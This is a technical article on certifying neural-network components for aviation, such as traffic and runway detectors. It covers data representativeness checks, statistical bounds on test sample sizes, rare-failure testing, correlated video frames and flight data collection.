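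Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried these measures on data from two experimental collision-avoidance systems that use small neural networks. VCAS issues instructions to climb or descend, and HCAS issues instructions to turn. Their inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, which makes the problem much simpler than one with camera images.

The data came from earlier experiments in a flight simulator. Each encounter started about 55 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and one began to avoid the other about 30 seconds before that point. The simulations produced 1.97 million rows of data. They were not designed to represent an operational design domain (ODD), so the data were used only to try out the method.

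The team first looks for a target distribution for each parameter. In order of preference, it should use real operational data, data from a trusted simulation, an assumption based on physics, or expert judgement or existing standards. It documents the source in each case. For this trial, the researchers relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions. They assumed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the aircraft's vertical speed, because extreme climbs and descents are uncommon. They assumed a uniform distribution for the time left until closest approach, because a simulation that records at regular intervals samples the countdown evenly.

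They first ran the chi-squared test on VCAS's time to closest approach, a parameter that they knew was close to uniform. The test rejected it however many bins they used, and the result got worse as they added bins. They therefore dropped the test as a criterion and rated D and V on these scales:

| Rating | D | V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
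| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The next table gives their results. Bin coverage is the share of bins with at least one sample.

| Parameter | Target | Bin coverage | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VCAS** | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
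| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| **HCAS** | | | | |
| Distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

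Relative altitude best shows why checking coverage alone is not enough. The ODD runs from 2,800 feet below the aircraft to 2,800 feet above it, and the data span 93 percent of that range and fill nearly 90 percent of the bins. Yet most samples lie within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude, while the target distribution is much wider.

Stefani and colleagues attribute the conflicting ratings for altitude to empty bins, which weigh heavily in D. For example, if seven bins with a target of 1 percent each are empty and the rest of the data are in proportion, D is 0.58, a fail, while V is 0.27, or moderate. To avoid relying on such cases, the researchers require at least one sample in every bin before they accept either measure. Only four of the eight parameters pass this check. Altitude does not, so its "good" rating would not count anyway.

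That rating has a more basic problem, because the published values of V do not fit the published formula. For VCAS's time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows gives a χ² of about 3. This is far below the limit of about 123 for 100 bins, so the test should have accepted the data, but it rejected them. Elsewhere the paper describes V as also divided by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins). If the calculation included this step, the published values are about ten times too small for the statistician Jacob Cohen's scale, which applies to the undivided formula. With the undivided formula, altitude would have a V of about 1.7, a clear fail, and distance would fall from excellent to moderate. The disagreement between the two measures over altitude is therefore probably an artefact. A team that adopts the method should recalculate V and check that the scale matches the formula.

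Even with that correction, the method has weaknesses. The thresholds are conventions. Cohen's scale was made for the behavioural sciences, and neither scale is linked to collision risk. Stefani and colleagues say that safety-relevant parameters need tighter limits before the method can support a certification argument. The share given to empty bins is also arbitrary. In the example with seven empty bins, lowering the share from one in a million to one in a billion would raise D from 0.58 to 1.06.

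The targets are even weaker. The researchers accept that the altitude data failed the check partly because they chose a broad target, whereas aircraft in real encounters tend to be at similar heights. The failure may therefore reflect a problem with the target more than with the data. Expert judgement can be a reasonable starting point, but a team could also choose a target that its data happen to match. EASA warns against justifying a choice after the fact, and asks the company to set requirements for its statistical method before selecting one.

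The rows are not independent samples either. Each encounter produces a series of rows that differ only slightly, so 1.97 million rows contain much less information than 1.97 million separate encounters would. This makes the chi-squared test even less suitable. It also makes a requirement of one sample per bin easier to meet than it looks, because one long encounter could fill many bins.

Finally, the study checked each parameter separately and did not examine their joint distribution. Suppose the target is an equal number of images with low and high sun, an equal number in clear air and haze, and no link between the two:

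| | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| **Low sun** | 49% | 1% |
| **High sun** | 1% | 49% |

The data pass both kinds of check, since each parameter matches its target exactly and all four pairs of values are present, yet low sun in haze makes up 1 percent of the data instead of 25. A team can find this error by also comparing the shares for pairs of parameters with their targets. With eight parameters this means 28 further comparisons, which a computer can do easily, but justifying a target for each pair is harder.

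### What ForMuLA and MLEAP found

An earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace had already shown the difficulty of a pass-or-fail test. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The project, which reported in April 2023, was mainly about mathematical proofs of a network's behaviour, but it also assessed the quality of the data. According to Stefani and colleagues, it used the chi-squared test and three alternatives to compare the time aircraft spent in each phase of flight with normal distributions.

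The ForMuLA team found that the chi-squared test could reject data that looked like a match for the target distribution. Changing the significance level could reverse the result, but the change would need to be justified. ForMuLA also had too few samples in some bins for a reliable test, while DLR had so many samples that the test rejected everything. The test is therefore most useful for medium-sized data sets, but a team cannot choose the size of its data set to suit the test.

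EASA also commissioned a broader project, MLEAP, which ran from 2022 to 2024. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), draws on more than 80 references and identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The partners selected about 20 methods for testing. They found that none was sufficient by itself and that all needed careful interpretation by experts.

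One method, principal component analysis, condenses the many numbers that describe each example into two, so the data set can be plotted in two dimensions. EASA's guidance suggests that gaps or clusters on the plot may reveal missing data. The MLEAP partners tried this on data from a collision-avoidance system for drones. These data are complete because they come from a full set of lookup tables, yet the plot still showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance. An uneven plot can therefore be a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that data are missing.

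The partners also studied photographs of damaged aircraft and enlarged the collection with altered copies of existing images. In EASA's slides, the points for the enlarged set are denser but cover a smaller area of the plot, which the partners interpreted as better completeness but worse representativeness. The pattern of activity in the neural network barely changed, so they concluded that the model had learned nothing from the copies.

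Simple counts were at least as revealing. The collection had 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. Its test set had just three images of lightning strikes, too few to establish how well a network finds such damage. An automatic tool also flagged 284 of the dent images as blurred and 143 as near duplicates. The tool reduced the work of inspecting images, but people still had to decide whether a blurred image was a fault or a realistic example to keep.

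The consortium recommends using both the ODD and the trained model to judge the data. The team uses the ODD to decide what to collect before training, then uses the model's errors to find where the data fall short. These errors are especially valuable for camera images, because nobody can list all the relevant features in advance. However, EASA warns that a team that changes its data because of errors on the test set may need a new, independent test set.

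EASA describes another approach for images, a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. The company has to show that this probability is high for suitable data and low for unsuitable data. The test does not need labels, so the company can use large amounts of raw video. But the company must supply the unsuitable examples, and a program that rejects night images may still accept images with an unfamiliar kind of haze.

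### Real frequencies and rare dangers

The MLEAP partners reported a trade-off between completeness and representativeness, which the traffic detector illustrates. If 1 percent of encounters occur in haze with a low sun, only 1 percent of a representative dataset will show those conditions. A network may learn little from so few examples, and a test may contain too few to measure its errors. Adding more would help with both, but these conditions would then be more common in the data than in real flying.

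The team can avoid this problem by using separate data sets for different purposes. It can add rare and dangerous cases to the training data, keep one test set in the proportions found in real flying, and build another test set from difficult cases alone. A further set of inputs from outside the ODD can test whether the system recognises that they are outside it. EASA asks companies to consider how representative the training, validation and test data are, so the company should record the intended distribution of each set and explain any difference from real flying.

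Suppose the detector misses 20 percent of aircraft in low sun and haze and 1 percent in all other conditions, and that low sun and haze occur in 1 percent of real encounters. In a test set with the real proportions, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%, which hides the 20 percent rate in low sun and haze. If half the test encounters had low sun and haze, the overall rate would be 10.5 percent, which would greatly exaggerate how often the detector fails in service. With one test set that has the real proportions and another that has only low sun and haze, the team can report both the 1.19 percent and the 20 percent. The requirements should set a limit for each, because a low overall rate doesn't protect a pilot who flies in low sun and haze.

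Enriched training data can also distort the network's confidence. If helicopters are much more common in the training data than in flight, the network may report them too readily. The team can detect this on the test set with real proportions, then use the validation data to choose a new threshold for reporting an aircraft.

Calculating the overall rate depends on knowing how often each condition really occurs. If low sun in haze made up 2 percent of encounters instead of 1, the overall rate would be 1.38 percent. Weather records and the sun's position can help estimate part of these proportions, but air traffic records are a poor guide to the encounters themselves because many rely on signals from onboard equipment, and the detector's main purpose is to find aircraft without such equipment. Until better records exist, a team should calculate the overall rate for a range of plausible proportions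 and base its safety case on the worst result.

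## Working out how much data is enough

A data set can contain every condition in the right proportions and still be too small. The number of examples a project needs depends on their purpose. The network needs enough training data to learn its task, and the team needs enough test data to measure the network's error rate precisely. Fifteen thousand independent images can be enough to measure an error rate to within one percentage point. Proving by testing alone that dangerous failures are rare takes far more data. To show a failure rate of one in a million, the team needs three million trials without a failure.

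### What theory says about training data

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a network's true error. It equals the error on the training data plus an allowance that depends on how many different functions the network could have learned. The limit holds only with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, because the error on any sample of data can be lower than the true error by chance.

The simplest bound starts with a single network whose weights the team fixed before it collected any data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that such a network looks better than it is. For n independent examples and a margin ε:

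P(true error − measured error > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Training breaks the condition, because the training program uses the data to choose the weights. Among a huge number of possible networks, some would do well on those examples by luck, and training may pick one of them. The bound therefore has to cover every network that training could produce. If there are M of them, the chance that at least one has a misleading score is at most M times the chance for one. Setting M·e^(−2nε²) equal to the accepted risk δ and solving for n gives:

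n = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

For a network with one million weights, each stored as an 8-bit number with 256 possible values, M is 256^1,000,000 and ln M is about 5.5 million. To hold the gap to 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence, the team would need 5.5 million / 0.0002, or about 28 billion independent images. A camera taking one image per second would need almost 900 years to collect that many.

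Networks of this size learn useful tasks from far fewer images than the bound requires. The bound is correct, but it covers every network that the weights could encode, including ones that training would hardly ever produce. More refined bounds replace the count M with a measure of the model's capacity, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, report that these bounds do not work for deep networks either, because the networks' capacity is so large. Newer bounds, based on the fact that a trained network can often be compressed, still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude, though they ranked networks in roughly the right order.

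*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) compares several error bounds in repeated trials. With 50 samples, the VC bound on the error was 100 percent, which is uninformative. With 5,000 samples, it was 44 percent, while the plain Hoeffding bound was 24 percent. The MLEAP Consortium warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalization, so a network with a better score may do worse on new data.

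A team should not use any of these formulas to decide how many training images to buy. EASA requires an upper limit on the generalization gap, which is easier to get from separate test data. Those data directly give an upper limit on the true error, and subtracting the training error from that limit gives the limit on the gap.

### Learning curves as a practical guide

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of training examples. To draw one, the team trains the same network on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of its data, and measures each version on the same validation set. Suppose the traffic detector gives these results:

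| Encounters in the training data | Aircraft missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.0% |
| 2,000 | 6.2% |
| 4,000 | 5.0% |
| 8,000 | 4.1% |

Two different formulas fit these four figures. If the rate follows 2 + 190/√n percent, the team would need about 36,000 encounters to reach 3 percent, and no amount of similar data would bring the rate below 2 percent. The formula 8 × (n/1,000)^(−0.32) percent, which fits to within 0.2 of a percentage point, has no such floor and reaches 3 percent at about 21,000 encounters. Four points are too few to show which formula is right, so it is safer to plan one doubling of the data at a time and redraw the curve after each.

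The slope still helps the team decide whether to collect more data. If the curve is falling, more data of the same kind will probably help. If it is flat, the cause may be wrong labels, a network that is too small, or a camera that cannot resolve distant aircraft, in which case more flying would waste money. The team should also draw separate curves for difficult conditions, because the overall curve can be flat while the one for low sun in haze is still steep.

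The unit on the horizontal axis of the learning curve also matters. Adding encounters or whole flights shows the value of new situations. If the added data are random frames from flights already in the training set, most will be near copies, and the curve may flatten long before the network has learned all it can.

### Measuring performance on held-out data

Once the weights are frozen, the team measures the network on test data that had no part in training. It has only one network to consider, so M is 1 and the term for the million weights disappears:

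n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 1 percentage point at 95 percent confidence requires ln 20 / 0.0002 = 2.996 / 0.0002, or about 15,000 independent samples. This number is the same whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that any two of the confidence, the margin and the number of samples determine the third.

| Margin | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
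|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 600 | 1,400 |
| 1 percentage point | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.1 percentage point | 1.5 million | 3.5 million |

Greater precision requires far more additional data than greater confidence. A margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples, whereas cutting the risk of a wrong conclusion from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes only 2.3 times as many.

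The formula works for any error rate, so it is too cautious for a network that makes few errors. If the detector misses 150 aircraft out of 15,000, the formula gives an upper bound of 2 percent on the true miss rate, while an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 1.1 percent. A team can use the formula to plan how much data to collect, then report the bound from the exact calculation.

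Making several claims from one test set requires more data than making one. If the team chooses between 20 finished networks by their test scores, M is 20 and the requirement doubles to about 30,000. This correction is not valid if the team changes each network after seeing the last score. The same reasoning applies to pairs of conditions. For the 700 pairs in the eight-parameter example, a margin of 5 points on every pair at 95 percent confidence overall requires about 1,900 samples per pair. Each image counts towards 28 pairs, so the minimum is about 48,000 independent images if they are spread perfectly evenly, which real data never are.

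The margin should come from the safety assessment. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive it for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the camera component to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. If misses in different images are independent, the binomial distribution gives the network a maximum allowable miss rate of 12.4 percent per image.

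Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent, which leaves 2.4 percentage points to spare, and uses half of that as the margin. With an accepted risk of 1 in 1,000 and a formula that covers errors in both directions, this requires 26,393 independent samples. The very strict system target allows such a modest target for the network only under the assumption that the 12 images fail independently.

### Testing for rare failures

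A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful when the whole system is allowed to fail only once in 100,000 hours. The best possible test result is then no failures, and the test must run long enough for that result to be meaningful evidence that the system meets the limit.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 95 percent confidence, a system with that failure rate should have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so:

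n ≈ 3/p

| Target rate per hour | Usual level | Failure-free hours | One aircraft flying continuously | 100 aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | C | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 years |
| 10^-7 | B | 30 million | 3,400 years | 300 years |
| 10^-9 | A | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 30,000 years |

A large fleet already in service can just accumulate enough hours to demonstrate a level C target, but a development programme falls far short. One failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p hours, or 474,000 hours for a rate of 10^-5. If the team retrains the network to fix that failure, the count restarts from zero because the retrained network is a new one.

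The hours must also test the function in question. Flight hours with no other aircraft nearby don't test whether a detector misses aircraft, so for this failure the team should count encounters. If a dangerous encounter occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and the detector misses one in 100 of them, the rate of missed encounters is 10^-5 per hour. A run of 300 encounters without a miss would support a claim that the detector misses no more than one in 100. A team could stage that many, but it would have to justify the figure of one encounter per 1,000 hours and show that its staged encounters are as difficult as real ones.

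### The infeasibility argument

In 1993, two papers argued that no practical test can confirm the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10^10 hours, so a test of one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

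Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One was a reliability growth model, which uses the history of faults found and fixed to predict the failure rate of the latest version. They fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as its developers removed six faults. They generously assumed that this trend would continue indefinitely. The developers would still have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

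The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli objected that real-time programs usually need most of their computer's capacity, and that somebody must also check whether each answer is right. The first objection has weakened because computing is now cheap enough for a company to run a network on recorded or simulated images on thousands of processors at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but note that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. For a camera system, the simulated images are a further source of doubt.

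In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. They showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours of testing therefore give even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free, but very little information about the next million.

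Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could confirm, before complex software entered service, that it met a target such as 10^-9 failures per hour. They did not conclude that such targets are absurd. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure of a given critical system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. Engineers often cite the paper for a fixed limit on what can be confirmed, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

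According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss a chance to reduce risk. He accepts that quantifying reliability will not be practical for every system.

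### How far prior evidence helps

The rule n = 3/p ignores anything known about the system before the test. In practice the team has reviewed the design, tested the parts and perhaps added a simple backup. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to take such evidence into account. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal. The method then uses whichever prior belief consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result.

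One example is a self-driving car that should be at least as safe as a human driver, with no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Without prior evidence, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, more than with no prior evidence, because the calculation includes the assessor's doubt.

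For a test with no failures and a claim at 95 percent confidence, their result reduces to n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − g), where θ is the prior confidence, p is the target and g is the more ambitious goal. The table applies this formula to flight hours, with a goal a hundred times better than the target.

| Target rate per hour | No prior evidence | 90% prior confidence | 10% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
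| 10^-5 | 300,000 hours | 75,000 hours | 519,000 hours |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion hours | 755 million hours | 5.2 billion hours |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test to a quarter of its length. That could make a level C claim feasible for a company with aircraft in service, but level A would still require 86,000 years of flying. At 95 percent prior confidence, the formula gives a test length of zero because the assessor already believes the claim. Littlewood and Strigini recognized this in 1993. They noted that an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants a median time to failure of a million hours, has to believe in the million almost from the start.

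The argument then depends on the source of the 90 percent. One possible source is a good record with the same development method. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent. But a project counts as a success only if its product achieved the very low failure rate, which only long service can show, and no company has ten learned components with such a record.

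Prior confidence also may not reduce the mileage needed after a death. In Zhao and colleagues' calculations, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 243 million miles by the classical method and 3.88 billion by theirs, even with 90 percent prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that only tests of the same software version can support a reliability claim. Zhao and colleagues allow some credit for tests of an old version if the assessor has grounds to think that the new one is no worse. After 69 million miles with the old version, the new one must drive 19 million miles if the assessor is 99 percent confident that it is no worse, and 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent confident. Retraining changes all the weights of a network at once, so even 80 percent confidence may be hard to justify.

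In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The log for a traffic detector should at least separate missed aircraft from false alarms and keep the images so that somebody can check both.

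### Why video frames are not independent samples

All the formulas so far assume that samples are independent. Successive video frames are not, and neither are successive rows from the same simulated encounter in the DLR study. If the network fails on one frame, it will probably fail on the next.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the same precision. For k approaches with m frames each, and a correlation ρ between the errors in any two frames of the same approach:

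effective size = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

A correlation of 0 means the frames are independent, and 1 means every frame in an approach has the same result. With 500 approaches of 200 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 frames are equivalent to 100,000 / 100.5, or about 1,000 independent samples.

| Approaches | Frames from each | Total frames | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 833 |
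| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 995 |
| 500 | 400 | 200,000 | 998 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 1,990 |

Doubling the number of approaches doubles the effective sample size, but a higher frame rate barely increases it. The first row shows that five well-separated frames from each approach give most of the precision of two hundred, which is useful because labelling is expensive.

With 100,000 independent images, the margin at 95 percent confidence would be 0.4 percentage points, but with 995 it is 3.9. The 3.9 figure is approximate, because Hoeffding's inequality does not strictly apply to correlated frames. It is stricter to treat each approach as one sample and use its average error, which gives 500 samples and a margin of 5.5 points. The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, and a team has to estimate the correlation from its own results by comparing how much the error rate varies between approaches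 with how much it varies within them.

Approaches are not fully independent either. Suppose that each approach counts as one result and that results from the same airport have a correlation of just 0.1. By the same formula, 500 approaches spread evenly over 5 airports provide as much information as 46 independent ones, and 500 spread over 50 airports provide as much as 263. Results from the same day or aircraft are also correlated, because one day's weather affects every flight in the area and each aircraft has its own camera, windscreen and vibration. A budget for more data is therefore better spent on new airports, days and aircraft than on longer recordings of those already sampled.

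*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector from the American company Xwing that was tested on 3,488 images from nine flights. If images from the same flight had a correlation of 0.5, the whole set would be worth about 18 independent images. The target was one failure in 10,000 approaches, which by the rule n = 3/p takes 30,000 approaches without a failure to show. Durand and colleagues estimated the failure probability from simulated cases instead of counting approaches.

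Xwing was careful to keep all images from one landing in the same data set. If a team splits frames at random, nearly identical images end up in both the training and test data, and a model can score well by memorizing them. The right split also depends on what the team wants to claim. Xwing deliberately trained on every runway where its aircraft were expected to land, so testing on new landings at those runways matches the intended use. To claim that the detector works at new airports, a team would have to keep whole airports out of the training data.

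Correlation is an even bigger problem when a safety calculation relies on several images of one scene. In Pai's example, a network that misses 10 percent of images fails to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000 if the misses are independent. If 1 percent of signs are in strong glare, where the network misses 90 percent of images, and it misses 9.2 percent elsewhere, the average is still 10 percent and the network passes the same test. But it fails to confirm nearly every sign in glare, or about 1 sign in 100 overall, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

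Failures in long operational tests cluster in the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of aircraft flying into rough weather, which puts increasing stress on the control systems. They found that assuming tests are independent is sometimes harmless but sometimes makes a reliability claim too optimistic. In some scenarios, a record with no failures even supports less confidence than a record with a few, presumably because scattered failures are evidence against clustering.

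### When test conditions differ from real ones

Every calculation above assumes that the test samples come from the conditions of use, in the same proportions, which Cima and colleagues require for any guarantee. Checking whether the samples are representative can support this assumption, but collecting more samples cannot.

Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of aircraft in 15,000 independent test images, all taken in summer. The formula gives an upper bound of 2 percent on its true miss rate. An operator then flies it all year, and a fifth of encounters happen in winter haze, where it misses 20 percent of aircraft. The real miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, more than twice the bound. Testing on 15 million summer images would have given a much tighter bound on the summer miss rate, but not on the year-round rate.

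If b is the upper limit on the error rate from the test and q is the share of operation in conditions that the test left out, the worst possible overall error rate is (1 − q)·b + q. With a limit of 2 percent and 5 percent of operation untested, the worst possible rate is 6.9 percent. When failures must be rare, even a very small untested share matters. If one flight hour in 100,000 falls in untested conditions and the system always fails there, those hours alone account for the whole allowed failure rate of 10^-5.

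Teams can also break the assumption themselves. When a network's results are poor, a team will naturally collect more difficult cases, but Kaindl and Kramer warn that this can make the training data differ from the test data. If the team adds such cases to the test data too, it can still weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as in the earlier example of low sun and haze. This doesn't work for a condition missing from the test data, because there is no result to weight.

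## Collecting flight data and using synthetic data

More test images cannot make up for conditions missing from the test, so teams plan data collection around the gaps in the data they already have. They can record some of the missing conditions in flight. Others are too rare, dangerous or expensive to fly, so teams simulate them. Simulated images are cheap and come with exact labels, but they never quite match images from a real camera.

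### Planning flights around the gaps

For each gap in the data, the team has to choose a place, date and time of day to fly. The sun is the easiest condition to plan for because its position is predictable. Suppose the traffic detector's data lack aircraft seen near a sun 7 to 10 degrees above the horizon, and the team flies near Zurich. The detector works from one hour after sunrise. In March, the sun is above 9 degrees by then, so the team has about 4 minutes each morning before it passes 10 degrees. This window is about 14 minutes in midsummer and about 27 in midwinter, and there is an equal window before the detector's evening limit. If each encounter takes five minutes to set up and fly, the team can complete five on a midwinter morning. The team can't schedule haze, so to collect data on low sun in haze it also needs an aircraft and crew on standby.

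Paul Smith directs flight testing at Acubed, a small Airbus division in Silicon Valley. His team had eight months to collect runway images at 100 US airports, chosen from those that Airbus A320s serve most, to test whether a sample of airports could represent all of them. The team needed at least four approaches at each airport, with 60% by day, 20% at night and 20% at dusk. The pilots flew by day in summer and at night in autumn and winter to get more hours of daylight or darkness. They covered one or two airports a day in the west and four or five in the east, where airports are closer together. The campaign took 81 flight days and finished about a month early, despite an engine change.

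Spreading approaches across many airports is useful even if each airport contributes only four. If results from the same airport have a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, 400 approaches at 100 airports provide about as much information as 308 independent ones.

Data for a traffic detector must include images of other aircraft, but aircraft rarely meet by chance, so Daedalean flew planned encounters. According to Avionics News' *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Avionics* (2023), one aircraft recorded while another acted as the target, and the two approached each other from different directions and at different heights and speeds. Each encounter lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and the camera took six images a second.

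Pilots in planned encounters keep a safe height difference, which biases the data in a way that more flying does not remove. An aircraft on a collision course stays at almost the same point in the view as it grows larger. An aircraft 150 metres higher instead appears to rise, from 3 degrees above the horizon at a distance of 3 kilometres to 17 degrees at 500 metres. The data therefore show close aircraft against the sky more often than a real collision would, and show few or none directly ahead.

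Data collection is also hard to plan for some targets. Daedalean told Future Transport News that its usual method does not work well enough for gliders, hot air balloons, paragliders and skydivers. Gliders are among the aircraft the detector is most needed for.

### Recording where everything was

An image is useful for training or testing only if the team knows what it shows. For runway images, the aircraft's own instruments can supply most of that information. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes an early project that began with images from a few landings at Toulouse. People had drawn boxes around the runway in a small fraction of the images, but they could not mark the distance to the runway or the aircraft's deviation from the approach path. The engineers therefore computed the labels from the aircraft's recorded position and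 tilt.

The calculation works out where the camera was and which way it pointed, then converts the known coordinates of each runway corner into distances from the camera. If the corner is X metres to the side, Y metres below and Z metres ahead, it should appear at this point in the image:

u = u₀ + f·X/Z,  v = v₀ + f·Y/Z

Here (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image, and f is the focal length in pixels. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) used the same method in *LARD* to build a public set of runway images. Someone marks the corners of a runway once, and the program then labels every image of it.

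Small errors in the aircraft's recorded orientation matter a great deal at long range. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a much larger successor to LARD, uses images 1,024 pixels wide that cover 60 degrees, which gives a focal length f of about 887 pixels. A runway 45 metres wide then spans 6.7 pixels at 6 kilometres, and an error of 0.1 degrees in the aircraft's heading moves the label sideways by 1.5 pixels. Engineers usually score a box by dividing the area it shares with the label by the total area the two cover. A box drawn perfectly around the runway would score only 0.62 against the shifted label. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) requires 0.7 for a runway detector, so that box would fail.

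Timing errors have the same effect. If the aircraft rolls at 10 degrees a second and the camera's clock is 10 milliseconds off, the recorded tilt is wrong by 0.1 degrees. The sensors therefore need a common clock. In a planned encounter, both aircraft need to share that clock, because a target crossing at 60 metres a second moves 6 metres in a tenth of a second, more than half the length of many light aircraft.

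Acubed equipped its collection aircraft, a twin-engine Beechcraft Baron, to meet these needs. An early trial with a camera behind the curved cockpit window showed that the idea worked, but the team then rebuilt the nose with a flat plate for the cameras to get more faithful images. It also added a fibre-optic inertial unit, which tracks position and movement precisely, and a laser altimeter for the last part of the approach. Light meters above and below the aircraft recorded brightness for night flights.

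### Labels, checks and versions

Computed labels show where an object should be, but a camera may not see it there. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used labels based on GPS positions in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a study by Airbus and the French aerospace university ISAE-SUPAERO. They warn that poor calibration can misplace the bounding box and that cloud can hide the runway inside it.

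Before labelling starts, the team needs a written rule for objects that annotators cannot see. If an aircraft is 3 kilometres away in haze and no annotator can find it, deleting its label lowers the miss rate without improving the detector. It is safer to keep the label, mark the aircraft as not visible, and report the results with and without such cases. The team can leave these cases out of training but must include them in the safety assessment, because an aircraft was present.

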